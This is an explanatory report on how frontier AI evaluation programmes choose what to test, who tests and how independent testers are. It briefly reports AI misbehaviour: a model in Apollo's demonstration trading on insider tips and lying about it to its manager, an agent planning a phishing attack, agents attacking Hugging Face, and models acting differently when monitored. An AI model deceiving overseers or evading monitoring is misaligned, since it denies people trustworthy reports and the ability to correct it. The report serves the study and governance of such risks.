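# How evaluation programmes for frontier AI models are designed

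## What an evaluation programme is

An evaluation programme for frontier AI is a standing arrangement for testing the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. It sets out in advance what to test for, who does the testing, how much access the testers get, who sees the results and what the results lead to. The companies that build these models (developers), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run programmes on their own models. Governments and a small number of independent organisations also run programmes. The first government body devoted to this work opened only in November 2023, and testers still call their methods immature.

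### Evaluations and their neighbours

The AI Safety Institute (2024), the British government's testing body, used "evaluation" to mean any assessment of an advanced system's capabilities, by any technique. That definition is a little narrow now. Evaluators also look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* includes checks on a company's safety protocols. Usually, though, someone gives a model questions or tasks, examines the responses and draws a conclusion about the model.

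A benchmark is one instrument for doing this. It is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a benchmark as "essentially a standardized test for AI". The article covers DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale AI built DualChem with the US government's testing centre and ran roughly 30 frontier models through it. The models generally got about half the answers right, and the best of them about 67%. Benchmarks are good for comparing models in this way, but a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without the underlying skill, so Scale keeps the DualChem questions private.

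In red-teaming, a human expert, such as a chemist or a hacker, tries to extract dangerous help from a model or to break its safeguards, the measures that make it refuse. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes two approaches. The expert may follow a scenario through known steps, such as the stages of a particular crime, or may start with only a goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. Red-teaming examines a model in depth but over a narrow range, and the institute's experts usually tested each scenario only once. For misuse, the institute also ran human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

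An audit, by contrast, examines the company. The auditor checks whether the developer has the safety procedures it claims, whether staff follow them and whether the records confirm this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Illinois law of July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of their catastrophic risk assessments from 2028.

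Verification, finally, means checking whether a system meets a requirement written down beforehand. Kalkar and colleagues would limit every such finding to a specific version of the system and to specific uses and users, and would list the parts left out of the review. If the model is updated, it has to be reviewed again. An evaluation can produce a score or a written description of concerns, but a verification has to produce a yes or a no. That makes verification much harder to offer for frontier models, for which American states and the federal government have yet to agree on the criteria. The AI Security Institute declined to treat its own evaluations as certificates for a related reason, which was that it thought the science too young to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

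### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Two demonstrations at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, both described by the AI Safety Institute, illustrate the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do. METR, an evaluation non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, presented an AI agent (a model set up to plan and act with little supervision) instructed to steal a student volunteer's login details. The agent planned a phishing attack, researched the student and drafted the email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. Apollo Research, another evaluator, put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio and told it that insider trading is illegal. One simulated employee then warned the model that the company might go bankrupt, and another passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time,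 and when its manager asked whether it had inside information, it often denied having any.

METR's demonstration concerns capability, meaning how far the agent can get when ordered to do something. Apollo's concerns tendency, or propensity, since nobody ordered the model to break the law. A tester should push a model as hard as possible to measure capability, but pushing spoils a test of tendency, which is meant to show how the model acts when nobody steers it. Apollo's scenario pressured the model with a looming bankruptcy, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. The institute acknowledged this and warned that a single example supports no conclusion about how often such conduct would occur in the real world.

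Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the full extent of an ability during a test. Testers reword their prompts, train the model further on relevant tasks, get around its safeguards, or build software that gives it internet access and queries it repeatedly. The result is the best performance the testers managed to get, so it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A more determined or better-funded user may get more. The AI Security Institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be near the level a well-motivated actor could reach. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. If testers tune their set-up on the same tasks they use for scoring, the score will be too high, so the institute kept the two sets of tasks separate.

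Poor elicitation is most harmful when someone compares the result with a capability threshold. This is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or regulator says that further safeguards or limits apply. A model that could reach the threshold with better prompting will then appear to be safely below it. The institute aimed to give each threshold a set of tests and to define, before running them, which results would count as crossing it. That definition is easy to leave out, but without it the threshold is only a description of an alarming ability, and a developer that dislikes a result can argue that the description does not fit.

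Another concern is validity, the degree to which a result supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a novice cause mass casualties, so testers use a harmless substitute, and the conclusion depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real thing. DualChem's 67% comes from 600 questions, and applying it to a would-be poisoner requires further evidence. Limited coverage is another weakness. The institute found that performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the others. Marking can also mislead. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking will pass an agent that made a huge mistake along the way.

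Evaluations are still useful despite these limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise results beyond the settings of the test. But he also thinks testing has produced fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue some long-term goal.

### The five design choices

An evaluation programme is the set of rules around a test, which involve five choices. Scope determines which models and risks the tests cover, and at what point in a model's life. The choice of assessor covers who does the work and the closely related question of who pays for it. Access is what the assessor may see and for how long. It may be limited to the finished product, or it may include a version without safeguards or the company's internal records. Reporting determines who receives the results and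 in how much detail. Consequence is what follows from the results, if anything.

Without outside intervention, developers make nearly all of these choices. Kalkar and colleagues observe that because developers hold the data, logs and models, they largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates models' abilities in biology, tested it before release, and NPR reports the terms. The scope was biology, and SecureBio cut it back. The assessor was external and worked by agreement with OpenAI. Access was planned for five business days but lasted four, although AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Reporting was better, since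 SecureBio disclosed these figures itself. The consequences were up to OpenAI, because the decision to release remained its own, and no law had required it to bring in an outside evaluator.

The choices also constrain one another. The AI Security Institute once sorted its testing into tiers by effort. Light, automated checks took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality control and a report. The standard tier, meant to support meaningful conclusions, took one to two weeks of testing, and the most thorough tier, with full expert red-teaming, could take several weeks. On that scale, four business days allow time only for the light checks, and the institute warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. SecureBio may well work faster than a new government office did, but whoever sets the timetable still decides much of the scope, regardless of what the agreement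 says.

### Who runs programmes

Developers' testing of their own models began as an internal practice, and in the United States it is still mainly a matter of company policy. Developers test a model, fix the problems they find and test it again before making a decision about its release. The public sees the results in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model and often gives little detail on how the company reached them.

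Britain has the oldest government programme. Ministers launched the AI Safety Institute at the November 2023 summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has described itself as a secondary check, not a regulator. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), its pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, but it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on goodwill. Its brief is nevertheless growing. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a late 2026 release from 10 Downing Street, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to developers that want independent evaluation, and said the institute would publish details of new international standards.

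The American counterpart began under President Biden as a division of the Commerce Department, and its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains the executive order of 29 September 2026, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, whose *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mandate. Under voluntary agreements, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

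It is hard to judge from outside how well the centre fulfils that mandate. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which is better access than many outsiders get. By November, AP was reporting that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House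 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

Unlike the British and American bodies, the EU AI Office has a statute to enforce. The European Commission set it up in 2024, and it supervises the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. NPR notes that the Act recommends that large developers engage third-party evaluators but does not require them to.

Governments also cooperate. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up organisations like the British one, and in 2024 governments agreed to link such institutes in an international network. The network is a forum for sharing methods and has no authority over developers. For example, in July 2025 the AI Security Institute published a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

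The remaining evaluators are independent organisations, many of them non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. Andrew Freedman of the advocacy group Fathom gave NPR an estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide for the whole field. Independent evaluators generally test unreleased models when a developer gives them access. METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. Some American states now offer evaluators official standing as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a public body licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated criteria. California passed a framework for IVOs in September 2026, but it does not require developers to use one.

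Arrangements that rely so heavily on goodwill came under strain in 2026. AI agents broke into government data and leaked users' information, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer with something like an employee's access. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord in which they pledged, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues complain that companies are rushing into agreements with evaluators they choose themselves, while much of the structure and knowledge needed for independent verification does not yet exist.

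## Deciding what is assessed

Setting the scope of an evaluation programme means choosing which risks or abilities to test for, what to test (a model, a product built on it, or the company behind both) and when to test it. In practice, these choices tend to be made together. Kalkar and colleagues observe that people picture independent verification mainly as a check on frontier models for catastrophic risks. But a programme concerned with catastrophic risks can also assess products and companies, and it need not test only before release, because a company could lose control of a model it never releases.

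### Who sets the list of risks

Developers decide most of what is assessed when they set their capability thresholds, since an ability without a threshold has little bearing on release. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) describes early versions of these thresholds. Anthropic's policy laid out three safety levels. A model's test results determined its level, and the level determined the safeguards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had similar schemes under other names. In the spring of 2024, sixteen companies also committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable.

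Developers' priorities often determine what outside testers assess. According to Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), the developers that involve external researchers before release do so mostly where the work fits their internal risk priorities. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) gives some idea of what those priorities are. The institute, a British research body, spoke to dozens of people who work on evaluations and concluded that commercial incentives lead large companies to favour tests of performance, and of safety problems that could hurt their reputation, over tests of problems that might matter more to society.

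Government institutes publish their own priorities. The AI Safety Institute's first list, from February 2024, covered misuse (chiefly chemical, biological and cyber), effects on individuals and society, autonomous systems, and the strength of safeguards. As part of the work on society, the institute's researchers tested a language model for bias in career advice by asking it to recommend careers for invented teenagers. The model recommended that a teenager who liked French and History become a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent, but only 13% of the time if they were less affluent. It usually suggested that the less affluent teenager become a historian. The American centre's priorities focus more on national security. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, NIST (2026) lists how well AI agents resist attack and the rapid evaluation of Chinese frontier models.

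American legislators mostly use the phrase "catastrophic risk", which appears in the Illinois audit law and in the main federal proposals. Its scope depends on the numerical thresholds attached to it. Kalkar and colleagues cite a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model that could cause at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", under which Paskov and colleagues include discrimination, inequality and damage to democratic processes.

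*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these lists using four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Company policies covered information security fully and the other three categories partially. The frontier AI laws of California and New York left out the social risks. The EU's code of practice covered the social risks partially and the other three categories fully.

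### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

The first reason to concentrate on catastrophic risks is limited testing capacity. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had about two dozen researchers and could not test every released model, so it chose risks that were significant and plausible, and that it or its partners had the skills to test. It also wanted to avoid being caught off guard by sudden progress.

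Advance testing is most valuable where the harm would be large and hard to undo. When a hiring tool turns away good applicants, some of them complain, journalists investigate, and the company can repair the tool. Waiting for the same kind of evidence about an engineered pandemic could mean many deaths before anyone acted.

Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus on catastrophic harm lets developers decide what is assessed. A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion excludes most of the harm that AI systems already cause. Because developers control much of the testing, an evaluator can be formally independent and still work under conditions that developers largely set.

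They also think that the evidence goes to the wrong people. A programme built around frontier developers is designed to answer the developers' questions, but many other organisations buy and use AI. In one survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said that their organisation used AI in at least one business function. These organisations need to know whether a tool is reliable and accessible in their own setting and how it affects their staff and customers, which a model's score on dangerous chemistry does not measure.

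Defenders of the catastrophic focus can reply that a risk is no less serious because developers also worry about it. It also isn't clear that developers' interests favour this agenda. If the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees were right, commercial pressure leads companies to focus on performance and reputation rather than on risks such as pandemics. Kalkar and colleagues also concede a good deal when they propose that lawmakers decide which systems need independent verification by considering, among other things, how severe and reversible the harm is and whether existing oversight can deal with it. Respondents to another survey they cite found independent verification useful mainly where harm is "severe or hard to reverse".

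Kalkar and colleagues could reply that severity depends on use. The same model may be used to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check. A test of the model's most dangerous abilities would miss that difference. As for scarcity, they do not want to review everything, and they accept that a developer's own testing or existing sector rules are sometimes enough. They also want assessors to specialise, so that an education expert would examine a tutoring app. This weakens the argument from scarcity but doesn't refute it, because by their own account the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' staff.

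The critics' complaint about who sets the agenda is stronger than their complaint about the focus on catastrophes. When the British institute chose for itself what to assess in 2024, it listed both cyberattacks and career advice, so a testing body can take severe risks seriously without dropping ordinary ones. Anthropic's draft raises a more specific problem, because a developer was proposing the level of harm below which government would leave developers alone. A legislature could solve that by writing its own definition, which could still focus on catastrophes.

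It is harder to decide whether to assess harms that are small in each case but very common. Brundage and colleagues checked their categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of failures. The categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier systems or did not cause very significant harm. But a small harm repeated across millions of users may add up to a large one, and a programme that considers incidents one at a time and discards the minor ones will miss it.

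### Models, products and companies

Most third-party testing so far has examined models. A finding about one version of a model is specific, and other testers can try to repeat it or compare it with findings about other models. But most people use products, which contain more than a model. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) lists system prompts (standing instructions from the developer), safety filters, retrieval systems that look up documents, tools for further training, and users' preferences among the components that shape behaviour.

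The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override the model's safety features. A government institute could then test one version while the public uses another, even if nobody intends to deceive. Mozilla found that most developers disclose too little about which version of a model is running and with which filters, so outsiders struggle to reproduce each other's results. The Ada Lovelace Institute also said that engineers who test an aircraft engine know fairly well how airlines will use it, whereas testers of a general-purpose model have to guess how it will be used.

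Kalkar and colleagues would keep each finding narrow, so nobody extends it to the developer, the model family or the brand. Brundage and colleagues instead widen the investigation to the whole company. Both proposals address the mistake of testing one thing and then feeling reassured about something larger.

Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways of making it. An auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier research model runs elsewhere in the company. Engineers may relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but contribute to the same harm when software chains many of its actions. A company may also protect its public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model,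 less securely. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

Their remedy is to consider a company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Governance here means who decides on releases, how staff respond to incidents, and whether people cut corners. Findings about the company as a whole should stay useful longer than findings about one model, because a company's decision-making usually changes more slowly than its models. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months.

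Findings about a company are much vaguer than findings about a model. Two auditors may form different opinions of a company's safety culture from the same staff interviews, whereas testers who put the same questions to a model can compare scores. Good procedures also do not guarantee a safe model. Company-based assessment is most useful for deciding which models and systems to test, but it is a poor substitute for testing them.

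### Models that stay inside the company

A programme that begins when a developer announces a release will never assess a model that the developer uses only internally, to write code or help build the next model. This gap is serious because internal tools may have broader permissions than the public product, and harm need not involve a customer, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

Model-based assessment could cover a purely internal model if the developer handed it over, since a test of hacking ability works the same way whether or not the model is on sale. But the tester has to know that the model exists and consider it worth testing. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute chose models by their estimated risk, based on the computing power used to train them and how accessible they were likely to be. A purely internal model ranks near the bottom on accessibility, however capable it is.

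Company-based assessment should be more likely to reveal an unannounced training run or internal deployment, because an auditor who can see how a company divides up its computing hardware can ask what each large block is for. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company that cannot account for all its hardware may not understand its own activities or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

Once auditors find a model, they must still test it, and they need access that few outsiders now get. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors may not know about internal deployments by default. They also say that audits thorough enough to rule out serious deception by the company are not yet feasible.

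The proposal by Kalkar and colleagues could also cover a developer's internal use of its own model, because the developer is then also a deployer, and the proposal treats high autonomy and severe potential harm as reasons for verification. But somebody would have to report the use. A programme intended to cover internal models therefore needs a trigger other than release, such as the start of a large training run or the first use by staff.

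### Before release, at intervals or in use

The obvious time to test a model is just before release, when the developer can still hold it back. Some legislators prefer fixed intervals, such as the annual audits in Illinois or the six-monthly assessments in one federal bill. A developer that releases a model every two months would release about six models for each annual audit. NIST also describes an agreement between the American centre and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal buying, to support evaluation during procurement.

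Brundage and colleagues propose that the faster something changes, the more often it should be assessed. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, and again after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor fast-changing matters such as product configuration. Each finding would include its assumptions and would lapse when they stopped being true. This is more sensible than any single schedule, but it depends on somebody knowing how to monitor a system in use.

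Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) studied the monitoring of AI models after release in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the American centre. They looked beyond release because testers mostly work in controlled settings, while users do things that nobody planned for. A model may also respond differently to the same input on different occasions. The centre held three workshops in April and May 2025, the largest with 157 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the material into six categories of monitoring.

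| Category | Question | A difficulty raised at the workshops or in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to compare its outputs with are often late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | The logs sit on many separate machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Companies know little about who uses the system and what they want from it |
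| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | Rules vary from place to place and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | A harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any single case |

These categories cover far more than catastrophic risk, although the centre's own tests focus on national security. Workshop participants discussed human factors more, and security less, than the papers did. Rao and colleagues suggest researchers may have neglected human factors.

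Other difficulties arose in every category. Participants had no trusted standards to monitor against and were often unsure what to measure. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the business that deploys it passes the information on, and companies have little incentive to report their own incidents. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them. Participants also left open how often to repeat an evaluation and whether to do so on a fixed schedule or in response to events, and one of the papers raised the question of when testers should stop.

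All of this is evidence about what people in the field think. The organisers invited the participants to the two smaller workshops, relied on notes instead of recordings, and stopped collecting papers in June 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026. They did not measure how common each difficulty is or test any monitoring method. Still, it is reasonable to believe practitioners when they repeatedly say they lack agreed methods. A law that only orders companies to monitor their systems would leave most of the hard decisions to the companies.

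### Whether a test is ready

A programme can choose a risk, an object and a date and still have no test worth running. In a RAND working paper that had not yet completed peer review, Paskov and colleagues proposed four requirements for evaluations under the EU AI Act. They intended the requirements as a basis for standards, but these can also help a programme judge whether a given thing can be assessed yet.

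Internal validity is the extent to which a result is true within the test itself and does not come from a flaw in the method. Many evaluations don't have enough of it. Rewording the questions can change the scores substantially. Even with identical wording, one researcher got noisy results from ten runs of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, when the model reasoned step by step. Testers can improve internal validity by running enough trials, using proper statistics and checking that the model did not see the questions in training.

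External validity is how well a test result predicts behaviour outside the test. Meta, for example, tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but did not account for users removing the safeguards, which they can do cheaply by training the model further. The result may have been accurate for the model as Meta supplied it, but it was a poor guide to the risk from a model that anyone could modify.

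An evaluation is reproducible if a tester gets consistent results with the same data, code, methods and conditions. It is portable if different organisations can run it on their own equipment without much extra engineering. Portability matters in Europe because the AI Act allows the developer, the AI Office and independent experts acting for that office to evaluate a model. Inspect, the British institute's testing software, is an early attempt to make evaluations portable.

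The British career-advice test does fairly well against these requirements. Another tester could repeat it with the same profiles and run it on another model. Its main weakness is external validity, and the institute wanted to base such tests on more realistic user behaviour. A set of chemistry questions has much the same strengths and weakness, so some everyday harms can be tested about as well as some catastrophic risks. An assessment of a company's safety culture does worse on reproducibility and portability, because the result depends on who asks the questions and how candid the staff are that day.

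A programme that ran only tests meeting every requirement would drift towards whatever is easiest to measure. Participants in the NIST workshops worried about this "streetlight effect", named after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Paskov and colleagues accept that reproducibility may not suit every evaluation and ask testers to justify its absence. Programmes would do better to use the requirements to decide how far to rely on each result. A test with doubtful external validity may justify investigating a model further, but it does not justify declaring the model safe.

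## Who assesses, and what makes an assessor independent

Companies and legislators tend to call an assessor independent if it is a separate organisation from the developer. This is a weak standard, because the assessor can still depend on the developer for its contract, income and access to the model, and its staff may have worked for the developer the year before. Whether an assessor is free to report its findings depends on several arrangements, and it can do well on one of them and badly on another.

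### Four parts of independence

An assessor's independence depends partly on who selects it, because whoever picks the assessor can avoid a strict one. In frontier AI, the developer usually picks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, describes third-party assessments as something its member firms arrange "where appropriate" to support their own assessment teams. Payment is a separate factor, since a developer can choose an assessor without paying it. A third factor is who decides the findings and who can soften, delay or block them, for example through a developer's right to review the report. The last is how close the assessor and developer are, through past and future jobs, shares, friendships and a common outlook on which risks matter.

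METR, for example, says on its website that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments but accepts access and free tokens from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Tokens are the units in which companies meter the use of a model, so free tokens amount to free computing. The site also marks each assessment as a partnership or as one with no company involvement. Of the 22 listed up to September 2026, 19 were partnerships. The other three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download. Taking no compensation supports METR's independence, but it assessed every American model on its list with the developer's agreement.

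Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose in September 2026 to supply embedded assessors, has a weaker claim to independence. Kalkar and colleagues cite the arrangement as one that the developer commissions and pays for. NPR found that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and that neither firm's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

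Taxpayers fund government institutes, so the institutes don't depend on developers' fees. But the British and American institutes need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and they answer to politicians. Governments also don't plan to do all the testing themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. The American institute once agreed to have Scale AI, the company behind DualChem, act as an outside evaluator. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would take a great deal of money and time.

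Licensed IVOs are harder to judge because they barely exist yet, and their independence will depend mostly on the licensing rules. The table gives rough ratings for all four models. A strong rating means the assessor depends little on anyone with an interest in the result.

| Model | Selection | Payment | Control of conclusions | Careers and shared views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Medium: it chooses what to test, but developers can refuse | Strong: taxpayers pay | Medium: it writes its own findings but answers to politicians | Medium: it recruits from the same small field |
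| Unpaid non-profit | Weak: the developer decides whom to admit | Fairly strong: no fee, but free access and computing | Medium: it chooses its methods but needs access next time | Weak: staff often know people at the companies |
| Paid contractor | Weak: the developer hires it | Weak: the developer pays | Weak, unless the contract protects its findings | Varies: a large firm may have few friends at the developer but other business with it |
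| Licensed IVO | Weak if developers choose from a list, strong if a third body assigns | Weak if developers pay directly, strong if a common fund pays | Medium: an overseer can review its work and withdraw the licence | Medium: a licence can bar conflicts but cannot enlarge the field |

### The argument from payment

Most proposals for reform start from a worry about money. Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

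1. The developer pays the assessor.
2. The developer can hire a different assessor next time.
3. The developer prefers favourable findings.
4. The assessor wants more work.
5. The findings involve judgement, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

Findings will therefore tend to drift in the developer's favour, even without anybody lying. An assessor may resolve close calls in the client's favour without quite noticing. And even if every assessor reports exactly what it believes, the lenient ones will win more contracts, so the market becomes more lenient.

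Credit rating agencies are the standard example of assessors paid by those they assess. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold, and as Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could take its business to another. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest business interests affected ratings. In the first, the team monitoring existing ratings at one agency judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The second compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

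Two of the premises need adjusting for frontier AI. The first, that the developer pays the evaluator, is false for METR, whose rule is to take no payment from developers for its assessments. But the argument works almost as well with access in place of money, because an evaluator that cannot see the next model has little to publish and so has a reason to keep companies happy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

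The third premise is less secure than it looks, because alarming results can benefit developers commercially. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that evidence of a model's skill at hacking or planning is also evidence that the model is powerful, and that developers can promote such findings in their system cards. Evaluators benefit too, since frightening results attract media attention. If he is right, capability tests may drift towards dramatic results. Developers have less to gain from a finding that their own safeguards or procedures are poor, so the premise seems safe for tests of those.

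### Enron and Gujarat

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the collapse of Enron as a warning. Enron also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees. According to the paper, the auditor ignored signs of fraud rather than risk losing a valuable client, and thousands of people lost jobs and pensions.

The case fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because one scandal cannot show how often paid auditors slant their findings, or whether Andersen would have been stricter if someone else had paid for the audit. It does illustrate that the audit fee may be a smaller temptation than the fees for other services. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit and set up a body to oversee auditors, but it still let companies choose and pay their auditors.

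Much better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the more polluting plants have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Yet auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the measurements themselves cost.

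Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these terms. They took all 473 plants that were eligible for the audits in two regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010. The other plants carried on as before. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
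3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and measured a random fifth of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Late in the second year the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the plants' auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with measured pollution in both groups.

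Under the old system, the reports were badly wrong. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and that 73% of all plants were between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread), and the dirtiest plants had reduced their pollution the most.

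False reporting did not disappear. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of plants in the narrow band for airborne particles, where the colleges found 14%. The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. A plant can still bribe auditors who earn more if nobody checks their work, and even auditors whose work is checked benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants still do the hiring.

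### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. Still, the old system in Gujarat resembles what several AI reformers want. Auditors were certified, had to rotate and could lose the right to practise, but they still produced false reports while plants chose and paid them. This is a reason to doubt that a licence would make an AI assessor independent. It is encouraging that the same firms reported more honestly on different terms, because a field with few experts cannot easily replace the ones it has.

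The checking is the hardest part of the trial to copy. The colleges could measure the same pollutants at the same outlets and compare their readings with the auditor's. There is no similar measurement of whether a model is dangerous. A second team could repeat a specific test on the same version of a model, and if the scores differed widely, someone could ask why. But the second team could not as easily settle whether the first had chosen the right test or pushed the model hard enough, and a friendly assessor would probably do the most damage in those choices. Paying people who assess AI models for accuracy would therefore be risky, because they might drift towards tests that are easy to repeat.

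Frontier AI also provides far fewer cases from which to learn which assessors are reliable. It has a handful of developers and a few dozen evaluators, while the trial had hundreds of plants and, in its first year, 42 audit firms. Assigning assessors at random could give a biology test to a team that specialises in hacking.

The regulator in Gujarat also had power over the plants. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure, and in the year before the trial about a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty. A truthful report could therefore change what a plant did. A frontier developer, by contrast, can usually refuse to take part if it dislikes an assessor's terms, and a truthful report may change nothing. The trial supports changing who hires and pays assessors, but it is much weaker evidence that this change alone would make models safer.

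### Moving the money and the choice

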